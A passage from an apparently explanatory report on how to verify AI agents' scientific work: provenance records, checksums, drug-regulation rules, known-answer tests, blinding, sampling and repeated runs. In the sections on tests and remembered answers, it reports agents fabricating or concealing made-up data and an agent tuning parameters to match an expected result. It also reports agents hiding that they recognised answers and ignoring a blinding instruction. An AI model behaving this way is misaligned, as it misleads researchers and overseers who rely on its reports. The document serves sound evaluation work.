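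Even if Mestre's team had published, the different names would have made an overlap hard to find, because a search for "array-associated reverse transcriptases" would not return a paper about "jumbotrons". Comparing the DNA sequences would have revealed it, just as comparing coordinates would have identified the Maya site. For unpublished work, the only check is to ask people in the field before announcing anything. Shipman's remark suggests that several of them could have helped in this case.

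## Tracing each number to its source file

Only Anthropic has the logs needed to find out how Claude noticed the repeats in ART. Checking a single number in a report requires much less, but the reader still needs its provenance, the recorded path back to the file and code that produced it. Suppose a report gives a river's average zinc concentration as 13.0 micrograms per litre. A reader who has only the report can do little more than judge whether 13.0 is plausible. With the provenance, the reader can open the spreadsheet, rerun the code and discover that the average included two −999 codes for missing samples.

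### What a complete record contains

A provenance record begins with an original file that nobody edits. People and agents work on copies, so they can start again if a cleaning step turns out to be wrong. When the original is on paper, the scan is already a copy, so the notebook is worth keeping in case a faint decimal point did not show up in the scan.

The record also needs the exact code and the version of every program involved. Hutton and Meyer's agent got very different protein counts from two versions of DIA-NN. Old code often stops working. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, cite a test of 10,388 biomedical notebooks (files that combine code with its results). Only 1,203 ran without errors, even though the testers had installed the software each one needed. Of the R scripts in Harvard's public archive, 12% ran. The most common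 causes of failure there were missing files, library versions and folder paths.

The record should also include every exclusion and conversion. A note such as "removed bad rows" is not enough, because a reader can't tell which rows were removed or who decided they were bad. For the zinc spreadsheet, the record would give the two row numbers, the code −999, and the reason for believing the code meant a missing sample.

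Each reported number needs its own link to the file it came from and the place within that file. Saving all the files in a folder next to the report is much less useful, because with 50 numbers and 300 files, a reader would have to guess which file each number came from, and several files might contain a plausible value.

Some AI products now keep part of this record automatically. Claude Science stores the code behind each figure, the software environment and the full history of messages between the user and the agents. Anthropic says in its announcement that the reviewer agent flags numbers it cannot trace, but gives no figures for how many it misses. The message history may be the only place where an agent explained why it dropped a sample, but a reader might have to search hundreds of messages to find it, so a separate list of exclusions would be quicker to check.

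### What a checksum proves

The record should include a checksum, also called a hash, for every file. MD5, a common method, produces a 32-character code. If someone recalculates the code years later and it matches, the file has almost certainly not changed by accident, because a randomly altered file has about a 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> chance of matching.

A matching checksum is evidence that a file has not changed since the checksum was first calculated, but not that its contents were ever correct. If a technician typed 150 instead of 15.0 in 1974, a checksum calculated with that error in the file would still match. The first checksum for a 1974 record could also have been calculated half a century later, and it would not detect changes made before then.

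A checksum can change even when the measurements haven't. For example, opening an Excel file and saving it again may update the stored date of the last edit, which changes the checksum. This is another reason to keep an original that nobody opens for editing.

An archive that needs to detect deliberate changes should use a newer method than MD5, such as SHA-256, because it is possible to construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum. It should also store the checksums separately from the files, since anyone who can replace both can make them match.

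### An audit of a working laboratory notebook

Penkov and Shen studied these links in practice. Their materials laboratory uses APS ELN, an electronic notebook in which people and AI agents store files, measurements and notes. Between March and October 2026 the notebook logged 7,710 entries and changes, 26% of them made by language-model agents.

Penkov and Shen traced eight studies from the sample to the stored numbers. People had recorded six of these by hand, with 26 numerical values in total. The notebook has small programs, called readers, that extract numbers from instrument files. When Penkov and Shen ran the readers on the attached files, 13 of the 26 values matched, 4 differed, and 9 were quantities that no reader extracted. The match rate was much higher for the three studies in X-ray optics (11 of 14) than for the other three (2 of 12).

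When a typed value doesn't match the value read from its source file, the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. For one coating, somebody had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the file reader now gives 8.97 from the same stored file. The file may have changed, the file reader may have changed, or the person may have averaged a different set of indentations. In the database, 62% of the files had no checksum, and none of the typed values had a record of which file reader or version had produced it. Nobody could tell from the database which explanation was right, even though the measurement was recent and the laboratory still existed.

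Another coating was recorded as 319.4 metres thick, presumably because someone meant nanometres. Penkov and Shen later added a rule that flags a value if its stated uncertainty is larger than the value itself or less than a thousandth of it. The rule would have missed this error, because the stated uncertainty was 15.3 metres, which is within both limits. An upper limit on coating thickness would catch it.

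Agents had recorded the other two studies, and they made a different mistake. They named the source file for every result, and the results that Penkov and Shen spot-checked matched the files. But the agents put all of this in free text and left the table for measured results empty. One agent process attached 397 files without storing any values in the table. A program could not easily check its notes, though a person could follow them.

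The laboratory's previous notebook, used from 2021 to early 2026, holds the records behind three published papers on coatings. It contains no explicit links between the samples and the papers. Samples match the published descriptions, but a future reader would have to find the matches by comparing the details.

### Reader values, Derived values and the drift check

To close these gaps, Penkov and Shen changed the notebook to record the type of source for every number. A "Reader" value comes straight from a file, and the notebook stores the file's identity, the reader and its version, and the name of the extracted quantity. The notebook calculates a "Derived" value from other stored values, and stores the formula, the formula's version, and each input with the value it had at the time.

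The notebook labels a number "Manual" if a person types it in or edits a Reader value. It labels a number "Unknown" if it has no recorded source, including when an agent enters the number without naming one. Most old entries will stay Unknown permanently because the notebook cannot reconstruct links that nobody saved. An archive of legacy data would probably start with a great many Unknown numbers.

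Some numbers also depend on a choice the analyst makes. To measure a coating's thickness, for example, an analyst marks one rectangle on the coating and another on the bare surface, and the software calculates the difference in height. In one of Penkov and Shen's tests, moving the rectangles gave results from 230 to 770 nanometres. The notebook therefore saves the rectangles' coordinates so that another analyst can repeat the measurement exactly or disagree with the placement.

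The drift check rereads the stored files with the current readers and compares the results with the stored numbers. It flags a value if the number or the reader's version has changed, or if the file is missing or unreadable. For a Derived value, it checks the inputs and then repeats the calculation.

Penkov and Shen tested the new design in two fresh notebooks. Language-model agents followed written instructions to record an X-ray study of a cobalt–carbon multilayer and a study of friction and wear on another coating. The agents were not allowed to type in any numbers. They attached 19 files and stored 45 Reader values and one Derived value. Every value passed the drift check, and every file matched its checksum.

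That is a weak test of accuracy, because the same readers had extracted the same numbers from the same files shortly before. The drift check will be more useful after months of software updates, but Penkov and Shen have not yet tested it over that long.

A better test was a separate script that calculated the numbers from the files without using the readers. It confirmed 44 of the 46 values to high precision, most to within three parts in a million and three wear measurements to within 0.23%. The other two agreed less closely, a friction coefficient to within 0.5–4% and a coating thickness to within 10%. Penkov and Shen's summary describes these two as confirmed only "to within an order of magnitude", which understates the agreement in their detailed results.

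These two values depend on segmentation, which is how the software selects the data to use. It has to find the coating and the bare surface in a height map to measure thickness, and choose which sliding cycles to average for the friction coefficient. The independent script used simpler rules, which probably explains the differences. 10% of the 355-nanometre thickness is about 36 nanometres, enough to matter when comparing two similar coatings.

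Four of the 44 confirmed values also need a closer look. They come from an agent's fit to an X-ray scan and include the thickness of the cobalt layer. The script matched them to about one part in 10<sup>15</sup>, so it must have read the finished results from the fit file, since a new fit would be unlikely to agree so closely. The notebook links these values to the fit file but does not link that file to the raw scan. A person could still find the scan because the fit file names it, but the drift check would not detect a poor fit.

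The results are good evidence that agents can keep usable records when the software requires it, but they come from two short studies in one laboratory, with file formats that the notebook could already read. Penkov also owns the company that develops the notebook. The two researchers used the documentation and source code of five other platforms to compare them with the notebook, and found none that links each number to both its file and the version of the program that read it. NOMAD, a platform for materials data, came closest, with one such record for each upload.

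### One number from file to report

The Derived value in the wear study is a good example to follow. A machine slid a weighted ball or pin back and forth over the coating, and three scans measured the cross-section of the groove it left. The wear rate is the volume of material removed, divided by the force and the distance travelled. The volume is the groove's cross-section multiplied by its length, and each cycle covers that length twice, so the length cancels out:

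*K* = *A* / (2*FN*)

Here *A* is the average cross-section, *F* is the force and *N* is the number of cycles. The record contains the following:

| Entry | Stored value | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Groove cross-sections (mm²) | 0.00620, 0.00553, 0.00621 | Reader |
| Force (newtons) | 9.81 | Reader |
| Cycles | 1,000 | Reader |
| Wear rate (mm³ per newton-millimetre) | 3.05 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | Derived, formula version 1 |

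The average cross-section is 0.00598 mm², and 0.00598 / (2 × 9.81 × 1,000) gives a wear rate of 3.05 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. A reader can start from the wear rate, find its five inputs, and open the source file for each one.

Now suppose, as an invented complication, that the instrument that scanned the groove was out of calibration and recorded every depth 10% too small. The true average cross-section would be 0.00664 mm² and the true wear rate 3.39 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Nothing in the record would look wrong. The files are the originals, their checksums match, and the formula is right. An independent script would also give 3.05 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, because it would start from the same depths. Other faults in a cross-section would be easier to find:

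| Fault | Checksum | Drift check | Independent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storage error alters the file | Detects it | Detects it if the result changes | Detects it if the result changes |
| Someone edits the stored cross-section | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| The reader has always calculated it wrongly | Misses it | Misses it | Usually detects it |
| The scan comes from a different coating | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
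| The instrument was out of calibration | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

To find the calibration error, someone would have to scan an object of known height or measure the groove with another instrument. If the laboratory learned that the instrument had been wrong since June, it could use the provenance record to list every number that came from the instrument's files after that date, then correct the cross-sections and recalculate the wear rates. This works best if the record also links each measurement to the calibration in force that day. Legacy archives often lack that link, and without it nobody may know which results to correct.

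A system can also misinterpret a number that it has linked to the correct source. For example, a link to a column headed "SO4" does not show that the laboratory changed its units halfway down the column.

### Rules for regulated laboratories

Laboratories that test medicines have had to keep traceable records for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects their data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). To meet this standard, the record of the wear measurement would have to identify who took it, be readable and date from the time of the work. The instrument's file or a true copy would have to survive, and the number would have to be right. American manufacturing rules also require laboratories to calibrate their instruments at suitable intervals.

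The main American rule on electronic records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 1997. Section 11.10 requires a secure audit trail that automatically logs who created, changed or deleted a record and when. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity explains how to apply such rules but is not binding. Both texts are older than today's AI agents and have no special provisions for them.

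The international rules for safety studies are similar. Slides from the Danish Medicines Agency (2024) quote OECD guidance that systems should keep full audit trails without obscuring the original record, and that people must give reasons for changes.

APS ELN would not meet this standard, because it logs who changed a value and when but overwrites the old number with the new one. None of the six platforms that Penkov and Shen examined, including APS ELN, both keeps a history of changes and links each number to its file and reader version. Chemotion and openBIS keep the history but don't make the links.

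Agents also make entries harder to attribute. In Penkov and Shen's laboratory, some agents wrote under Penkov's account, and two others shared an account. The log marked their entries as coming from software, but the account name alone would not identify which agent made a mistake. A regulated laboratory would probably need a separate account for each agent and a named person responsible for it.

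The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) contains the European Union's rules for computer systems in medicine manufacturing. It tells manufacturers to consider an audit trail based on a risk assessment, and to document the reason for any change or deletion that affects regulated data. The 2011 text still applies while a revised version is being prepared. The draft, reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, explicitly refers to ALCOA+, which adds requirements such as completeness to the five ALCOA principles.

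PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, has published a consultation draft of a new annex on AI, *Annex 22*. The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning good manufacturing practice applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, a qualified person has to make sure the output is suitable.

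Under this draft, a manufacturer could not let a language model read the purity of a medicine from an instrument file and enter it in the batch record. The draft does not address code written by a language model, so it is less clear whether the manufacturer could have the model write a program to read the file, which people would then test and approve. An ordinary program gives the same output every time, so the reason for the ban would not apply to it.

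The ban may be dropped. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments on the draft, as EMA (2026) reported in February, and many respondents wanted a case-by-case assessment of risk rather than a ban. At a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, described in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how reliably safeguards could prevent or detect fabricated data, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards.

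The agency's inspectors planned to send final texts of both annexes to the European Commission by the end of 2026, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a data group's meeting gave early 2027 as Annex 22's expected publication date. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, when consultant Sachin Bhandari wrote about it in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online).

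Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of incidents at its factories. Each rating looked reasonable, and staff approved it. When the company compared several months of ratings, it noticed that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so its reports lacked the words that the tool associated with high risk. An inspector who read the approval records one at a time would have seen no problem. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

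## Tests with known answers

A complete provenance record lets a reader rerun an analysis, but if the method was wrong, the rerun will give the same wrong answer. A known-answer test can expose the mistake. The checker gives the system data whose correct result the checker already knows, then compares the two answers. There are four main kinds:

| Test | What the checker knows | What it is good at catching | What it misses |
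|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A published result from the same data | Large mistakes anywhere in the analysis | Mistakes that the original researchers also made |
| Injection | The size of an artificial signal in otherwise real data | Steps that remove or weaken a real effect | Ways in which real signals differ from the artificial one |
| Closure | The truth behind simulated data | Mistakes in the code that corrects or fits the data | Differences between the simulation and the real instrument |
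| Planted faults | Which input files are damaged, and how | Failure to notice bad data | Kinds of damage that nobody thought to plant |

### What the four tests catch

Reproduction is usually the easiest test to set up for an old archive, because somebody has often published a result from it, but agents often fail it. In *PRBench*, agents had to reproduce computations from published physics papers in 30 tasks. Several understood the methods moderately well, but in March 2026 the best system scored 34% overall, and no system got any task completely right.

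Comparing only the final number can miss errors in earlier steps. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) describes models preparing data from a longitudinal study. The weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and its variables looked well formed, but it had handled missing values wrongly when deriving each person's sex. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset revealed the error.

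The system's stated conclusion also needs to be compared with the known answer, separately from its estimates. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), the researchers told two coding agents to try several defensible methods and choose the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The agents' estimates barely changed, but one agent reversed its verdict on the hypothesis.

An injection test can catch an analysis that discards the events it is meant to find. Suppose an agent searches decades of monthly zinc readings from a river, which average 15 micrograms per litre, for signs of spills. A checker copies the record and simulates spills by raising the readings in random months by 20, 40 or 80 micrograms per litre. The agent finds nearly all the spills of 20 and 40 but none of the spills of 80, because its cleaning step discards every reading above 60 as a typing error. Without the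 test, the agent would have reported that the river had never had a large spill.

The artificial spills are added to the real record, which has gaps and odd readings that a simulation might not reproduce. But a real spill might last two days and fall between monthly samples, so a system that finds every artificial spill could still miss most real ones.

A checker should also test what the system reports when there is nothing to find. *When AI Does Science* (2025) compared three Kosmos findings in radiation biology with results from randomly chosen sets of genes. One finding was well supported, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. Random sets are an imperfect comparison because genes in a real pathway tend to act together.

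A closure test runs the analysis on simulated data, where the correct answer is known. Suppose a simulated detector records 80% of particles, so the analysis divides each count by 0.8. From 1,000 particles the detector records 800, and the corrected count is 1,000. If the agent had divided by 0.8 twice, the result would be 1,250 and the test would expose the mistake. But if the real detector records only 75% of particles, 1,000 real particles give a corrected count of 938, which is 6% too low even though the code passes the closure test. Repeating the test with a second simulation would show how much the result depends on the first one, but ALEPH has only one.

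Planted-fault tests measure whether a system notices bad input. In *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted faults that produced no error message in batches of output from programs that check crystal structures. Their system, DREAMS, had a balanced accuracy of 0.92. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty batches caught and the share of sound batches correctly passed, so a system that passed everything would score 0.5. A simpler agent, which had the same tools but decided for itself what to check, scored 0.82. It mostly missed faulty files among files that the programs had accepted. A baseline that used only the language model missed almost every fault. Chen and colleagues both built the system and chose the faults, so DREAMS may do worse on faults they did not think of.

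The simplest fault to plant is an empty file. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) cites a test in which seven models were given empty or insufficient data. When forbidden to report failure, the models made up data in 57.1% of runs and concealed it in 20.6%. When they were allowed to report failure, concealed fabrication fell to 3.2%, but they still made up data in 55.6% of runs. A checker therefore has to examine the agent's results as well as what it admitted.

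### Remembered answers and adjusted analyses

The main weakness of a reproduction test is that the answer is public. A language model may have learned it in training, or an agent may look it up.

Models sometimes replace the data they are given with facts learned in training. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Llama4-Scout received a deliberately false date for the Battle of White Mountain, 2013, and instructions to keep every value exactly as given. It wrote 1620, the real date. An agent that replaced an old measurement in this way could match the published result more closely than one that used the values in the file.

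One way to measure an agent's memory of published results is to ask for the answer without supplying the data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave an agent only a paper's reference and main claim, then asked for the size of the effect. The researchers flagged the paper if the agent's answer was within 0.05 of the published value in Cohen's *d*, which measures differences in standard deviations. Some answers will match by chance; the share would be about 10% if guesses and published values were both spread evenly between 0 and 1.

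To measure memorisation, *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test based on astrophysics papers, required agents to answer without running code. By this measure, they had memorised under 9% of the answers, though the paper cautions that the true figure could be higher. Even when the average is low, a model may remember a particular well-known result. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents rebuilt biological AI tools from three papers, and a language model searched their transcripts for details that were not in the supplied materials. It flagged 17 of 24 attempts for one paper, but only 4 of 24 and 3 of 24 for the other two.

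Agents may recognise a result without saying so. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports signs that Claude Opus 4.1 remembered a published finding, although it never mentioned this during the analysis. The model could also guess well without running any experiments when only a few answers were plausible.

An agent that has the expected answer can adjust its analysis until its results match. In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how Claude Opus 4.5 did this in a theoretical calculation. It changed parameters to make plots agree, dropped a source of uncertainty as too large, and altered a curve to make it smoother. The resulting plot looked similar to the correct one that Schwartz eventually published, so looking at it would not have revealed the problem, which he found by checking the steps.

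An agent can also bias a result without knowing the answer, by looking at the data while it chooses a method. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) gave eleven language models data from experiments with no real effect. Each model tried different statistical adjustments over ten rounds and then reported whether the effect was significant. A significant effect should have appeared in 5% of experiments.

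| How the model worked | Experiments with a false positive |
|---|---:|
| Saw each result on the full data before choosing the next method | 9.6–12.5% |
| Fixed each method before seeing the next batch of data | 5.4–7.9% |
| Same methods as in the row above, rerun on all the data, with the most significant reported | 8.8–12.1% |

The methods in the last two rows are identical, so the protection came from fixing each one before the data arrived.

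### Kosmos and an unpublished result

Testing a system on an unpublished result removes the risk that the answer was in its training data. Mitchener and colleagues did this with the data on cooled mice. The original experimenters had activated brain cells that lower body temperature in mice. They let six mice cool, kept five warm, and compared both groups with six control mice. Before the original analysis was public, Kosmos received a table of the amounts of metabolites (small molecules) in the animals' brains.

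Like the researchers, Kosmos found that the main change was in the processing of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top 15 metabolites were also in the researchers' top 15, far more than expected by chance. Two random lists of 15 from, say, 300 metabolites would share fewer than one on average. Kosmos's fold changes, which compare the amounts in cooled and control mice, matched the researchers' almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.998.

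The two sets of fold changes were unlikely to differ much, however, because the input was already processed. It listed named molecules and their amounts instead of the mass spectrometer's signals, and a fold change calculated from those amounts is little more than a ratio of averages. If the processing had misnamed a molecule, both analyses would have repeated the mistake and *R*² would still have been 0.998. The overlap of nine in 15 is probably better evidence about Kosmos's own choices, because a ranking also depends on which statistical test the analyst uses.

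This was also one of the three studies whose preliminary runs gave different results, so the published run was not the first attempt. Although the result could not have been in Kosmos's training data, its literature agent found earlier papers on nucleotide recycling in the cold, which made the interpretation easier. The original study has since appeared as a preprint, so newer models may have been trained on it and the same test would now be weaker.

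### Changing or disguising the answer

Each simulated dataset can have a different true answer. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Just Furnish Context*, uses this to combine closure and injection tests. An agent develops an analysis using one simulated dataset from the CMS detector. The evaluators then freeze the code and run it offline on at least ten hidden datasets with different true values and different detector distortions. An agent that always reports the accepted Higgs mass of 125 GeV will be badly wrong on a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV.

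For each dataset, the penalty relative to an expert's analysis is

Δ = ln(σ/σ<sub>ref</sub>) + ½(*z*² − 1)

where σ is the agent's uncertainty, σ<sub>ref</sub> is the expert's, and *z* is the agent's error divided by σ. Suppose an agent's typical error equals the expert's uncertainty. If it reports that uncertainty honestly, the penalty is zero. If it reports half of it, the first term falls by 0.69 but *z* doubles to 2, and the penalty is 0.81. Reporting twice the honest uncertainty costs only 0.32, so the score punishes overconfidence more than caution.

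The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 60% of the expert's score, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 31%. The agents underestimated their uncertainties far more often than they overestimated them. A comparison with a single published value could not have shown this tendency, because one large or small error may be due to chance.

Novák and colleagues also checked the test by submitting deliberately flawed analyses. In the task of measuring the Higgs mass and signal strength, an analysis that reported a memorised value got less than 1% of the expert's score, one that skipped a calibration got 4%, and one that understated its uncertainties got 34%. But the hidden datasets all rely on simulations of one experiment, so the test would not reveal an analysis that works only because the real detector and the simulation share a fault.

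*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) has 52 tasks drawn from real laboratory records, in which agents request experiments to work out what the laboratory later discovered. To check whether agents were recalling the answers from memory, Wan and Zhu also tested them without experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2 out of 100 under normal conditions but passed none of the tasks without experiments.

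For a real archive with a famous result, the checker can disguise the data instead. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), hiding the names of potential cancer drug targets changed 16% of a model's top-20 predictions, but the model still found the same validated targets. With the names visible, it had ranked well-known targets above obscure ones with stronger data.

The checker can disguise the numbers with a hidden offset or scale factor. If the published average for zinc is 15.0, the checker can multiply every reading by 1.37 before the agent opens the file. A correct analysis will then give about 20.6, and adjusting it to reach 15.0 will make it wrong. Once the code is final, the checker divides the answer by 1.37. *JockeyBench* (2026) similarly applies a random scale and offset to horse-racing data and replaces the column names, but whole numbers remain partly recognisable.

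The disguise has to preserve whatever the analysis relies on. Multiplying all the ions in a rain sample by the same factor keeps the charges in balance, but adding a constant to each would not. Multiplying every cell by 1.37 would turn the missing-value code −999 into −1,368.63, so the checker has to leave such codes unchanged. Because a common factor doesn't change *p*-values, it won't stop an agent from searching for a significant result.

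Telling the agent not to aim for the published answer is easier than withholding it, but works only if the agent follows the instruction. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) relied on such an instruction. Badea and colleagues had given their agents ALEPH's thrust paper, so comparing the agents' results with it was not a blind test.

### Staged unblinding in Just Furnish Context

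Blinding means hiding the decisive part of the data until the method of analysis is fixed. Moreno and colleagues built staged blinding into Just Furnish Context. The agents first work with simulations and with real events outside the decisive region. They fit an artificial dataset in which every count equals its expected value, and check that the fit recovers an injected signal of known size.

Next, the agents fit a random 10% of the real data in the decisive region. The framework uses a fixed random seed, so rerunning the code selects the same events and the agents can't keep drawing new samples until one looks good. This stage can reveal problems that don't appear in the simulation, such as a background that doesn't match the data or a fit that fails.

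The software then pauses and gives a human a draft report, the main results and a seven-point checklist. The checklist covers whether the background model passed its tests, whether the fit recovered injected signals and whether the 10% sample showed anything unexpected, among other points. The human can approve the full analysis, request changes or stop it. After approval, the agents analyse all the data and compare the result with the 10% sample and the simulated expectation.

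An error that affects every stage equally, such as a wrong calibration in the files, can go undetected at all of them. A poor assumption about the background, like the arbitrary top-quark uncertainty in the Higgs analysis, can also go undetected. The agents replaced that uncertainty only after the full fit, so the final value was no longer blind, and Moreno and colleagues rightly give the results from before and after the change.

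Small errors can also pass the 10% stage. A result from a tenth of the data has about 3.2 times the statistical uncertainty of the full result. An error twice as large as the full result's uncertainty would therefore be only about 0.6 times the 10% result's uncertainty, which is too small to notice.

The blinding depends on a standing instruction to the agents: "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved." Moreno and colleagues observe that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. Keeping the data in a folder the agents have no permission to open would be safer.

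Even perfect blinding of this kind hides only the data. An agent repeating a LEP measurement may know the published value, and from the 10% sample onwards it can see how far its own result is from that value. Multiplying the result by a secret factor would help, if the human removed the factor only after the method was final.

### How many records to check

For transcriptions and other record-by-record work, the checker can compare a random sample with the originals and calculate how much a clean result proves. If a share *p* of all records is wrong, the chance that *n* random records contain no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 records,

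(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

If 300 random records contain no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%. For any error-free random sample of *n* records, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Records checked | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
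| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Even if a random sample of 300 records contains no errors, the full archive of 100,000 could contain about 1,000 errors. Scattered misreadings might hardly change a long-term average, but a single one could create a false record high.

The calculation assumes that the checker notices every error and that errors occur independently. If an agent misreads the units in one file, every row in that file will be wrong. Checking 300 rows from only 10 files is then closer to 10 tests than to 300, and 10 clean files leave an upper bound of 26%. It is better to spread the sample over as many files as possible.

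Rare formats need their own samples. Suppose 200 of an archive's 10,000 records come from an old instrument with an unusual file format. A random sample of 300 will include about six of them. If all 300 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for the whole archive is 1%, but the rate for that format could still be as high as 39%. Lowering the format's bound to 5% takes a sample of 59 of its records with no errors. The same applies to different handwriting and to periods when the laboratory used different units.

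The bound also applies only to the archive the sample came from. An agent that passed on files where −999 means a missing value may fail on files that use 0, because 0 could also be a real reading. Nor does a pass apply to new code, even if the same model wrote it. In one task, Novák and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same prompt three times, and the analyses scored between 8% and 89% of the expert's score. A laboratory that moves to another archive can reuse its old tests to check that the software still works, but people will need to work out the correct answers for a fresh sample of records.

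## Repeated runs, AI reviewers and human experts

For most new results, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. A laboratory can still get a second opinion by running the agent again, having other agents review the work, or asking a human expert. A second opinion is most useful when it is unlikely to repeat the original analysis's mistakes.

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose an agent gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, and a laboratory runs it five times and takes the majority answer. The vote is wrong only if at least three runs are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is

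10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

so voting reduces the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But if all the runs share a mistaken assumption, they will all give the same wrong answer. The middle column of this table assumes that this happens on 10% of questions, which accounts for half of the agent's errors.

| Number of runs | All errors independent | Half of errors shared by every run | All errors shared |
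|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10% | 20% |

When half the errors are shared, as in the middle column, the error rate can never fall below 10%, however many runs the laboratory does. Shared errors also make unanimous agreement weaker evidence that a result is correct. Five runs that agree are wrong in about 0.1% of cases if all errors are independent, but in 17% of cases if half are shared, which is only slightly better than a single run.

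In the zinc spreadsheet, a vote among the five runs would probably remove a misread digit, because the other runs would read it correctly. But if all five treated −999 as a concentration, they would all report an average of 13.0 instead of 15.0. In the virus-sequence test, GPT-5.5 repeated many of its mistakes across runs.

Taking a majority vote across repeated runs can make results worse. If an agent gets a hard question wrong 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five runs will be wrong 68% of the time.

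### Repeated runs in Kosmos and Robin

Mitchener and colleagues used repeated runs to check two of Kosmos's seven discoveries. In one, Kosmos reported that proteins in the extracellular matrix, the material around cells, decline in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease as the disease protein tau builds up, and that the decline speeds up at a certain point. The other concerned flippases, proteins that help to keep a particular fat on the inside of a cell's membrane. Kosmos proposed that some neurons lose flippases with age, which exposes the fat and prompts the brain's immune cells to remove those neurons.

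| Claim | Data | Runs that supported it |
|---|---|---:|
| Matrix decline speeds up | Original data | 5 of 5 |
| Matrix declines | Published data on human neurons | 5 of 5 |
| Neurons lose flippases | Original mouse data | 5 of 5 |
| Neurons lose flippases | Another group's mouse data | 5 of 5 |
| Neurons lose flippases | Published human Alzheimer's data | 4 of 5 |

Most of the prompts contained the claim, which makes the total of 24 out of 25 weaker evidence. The prompt for the first test also included the position of the breakpoint (0.5754) and the increase in the rate of decline (3.47-fold). The prompt for the second test left out the claim, and the agent only had to calculate a matrix score and compare three groups of samples. That was a fairer question, but it didn't test whether the decline speeds up. A good control would be to give the agent a false claim, such as a breakpoint at 0.3,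 and count how many runs supported it.

The five runs on the original matrix data also used the same input, in which researchers had already ordered the samples by tau build-up. If they had misplaced some samples, this could have created a false breakpoint, and every run would probably have found it.

Four of five runs on human data supported the flippase claim, as did all five on the original mouse data. The human result is arguably better evidence, because a fault in the mouse data couldn't have affected it. But five runs on one dataset are still only one independent test of the biology. The human-data run that didn't support the claim is also worth checking, since it may have been the only one to avoid a mistake such as treating thousands of cells from a few donors as independent.

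Agreement is lower when the agent has to find the claim for itself. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that independent Kosmos runs may not make the same discoveries.

Robin routinely repeats its analyses. It can launch ten copies of its data-analysis agent, Finch, on the same data and combine their conclusions (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). In an RNA experiment on retinal cells, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues compared eight runs and looked for genes identified as changed in more than half of them. This should remove many of the chance errors of a single run. However, a person had matched the RNA sequences to genes beforehand, so an error at that stage would have affected all eight runs.

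Ghareeb and colleagues also compared Finch with a human analyst on whether ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, helps retinal cells to swallow debris. Both found that the drug increased this activity, but from the same data Finch estimated a 7.5-fold increase and the human a 1.75-fold increase. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the version of the paper published in *Nature* a year later gives a 1.89-fold increase, close to the human's figure.

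The only difference in method that Ghareeb and colleagues describe is that the human subtracted background light, which was minimal. This can't explain the gap, because subtracting the same amount from both readings raises their ratio, and the human's ratio was lower. A more likely cause is gating, the choice of which cells to count. If every Finch run had made the same gating choice, they would all have produced 7.5.

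### A panel of AI reviewers

An AI reviewer looks for faults in the finished work. Such reviewers were not standard in early AI scientist systems. Of the seven compared in *The more you automate, the less you see*, only the first version of The AI Scientist had a reviewing stage.

Moreno and colleagues assigned a panel of AI reviewers to the most important phases of Just Furnish Context. The physics reviewer on this panel receives only the original request and the document under review, without the framework's instructions, checklists or earlier feedback, so it works much like an outside referee. This precaution is sensible because a reviewer that followed faulty instructions would probably approve work that followed them too.

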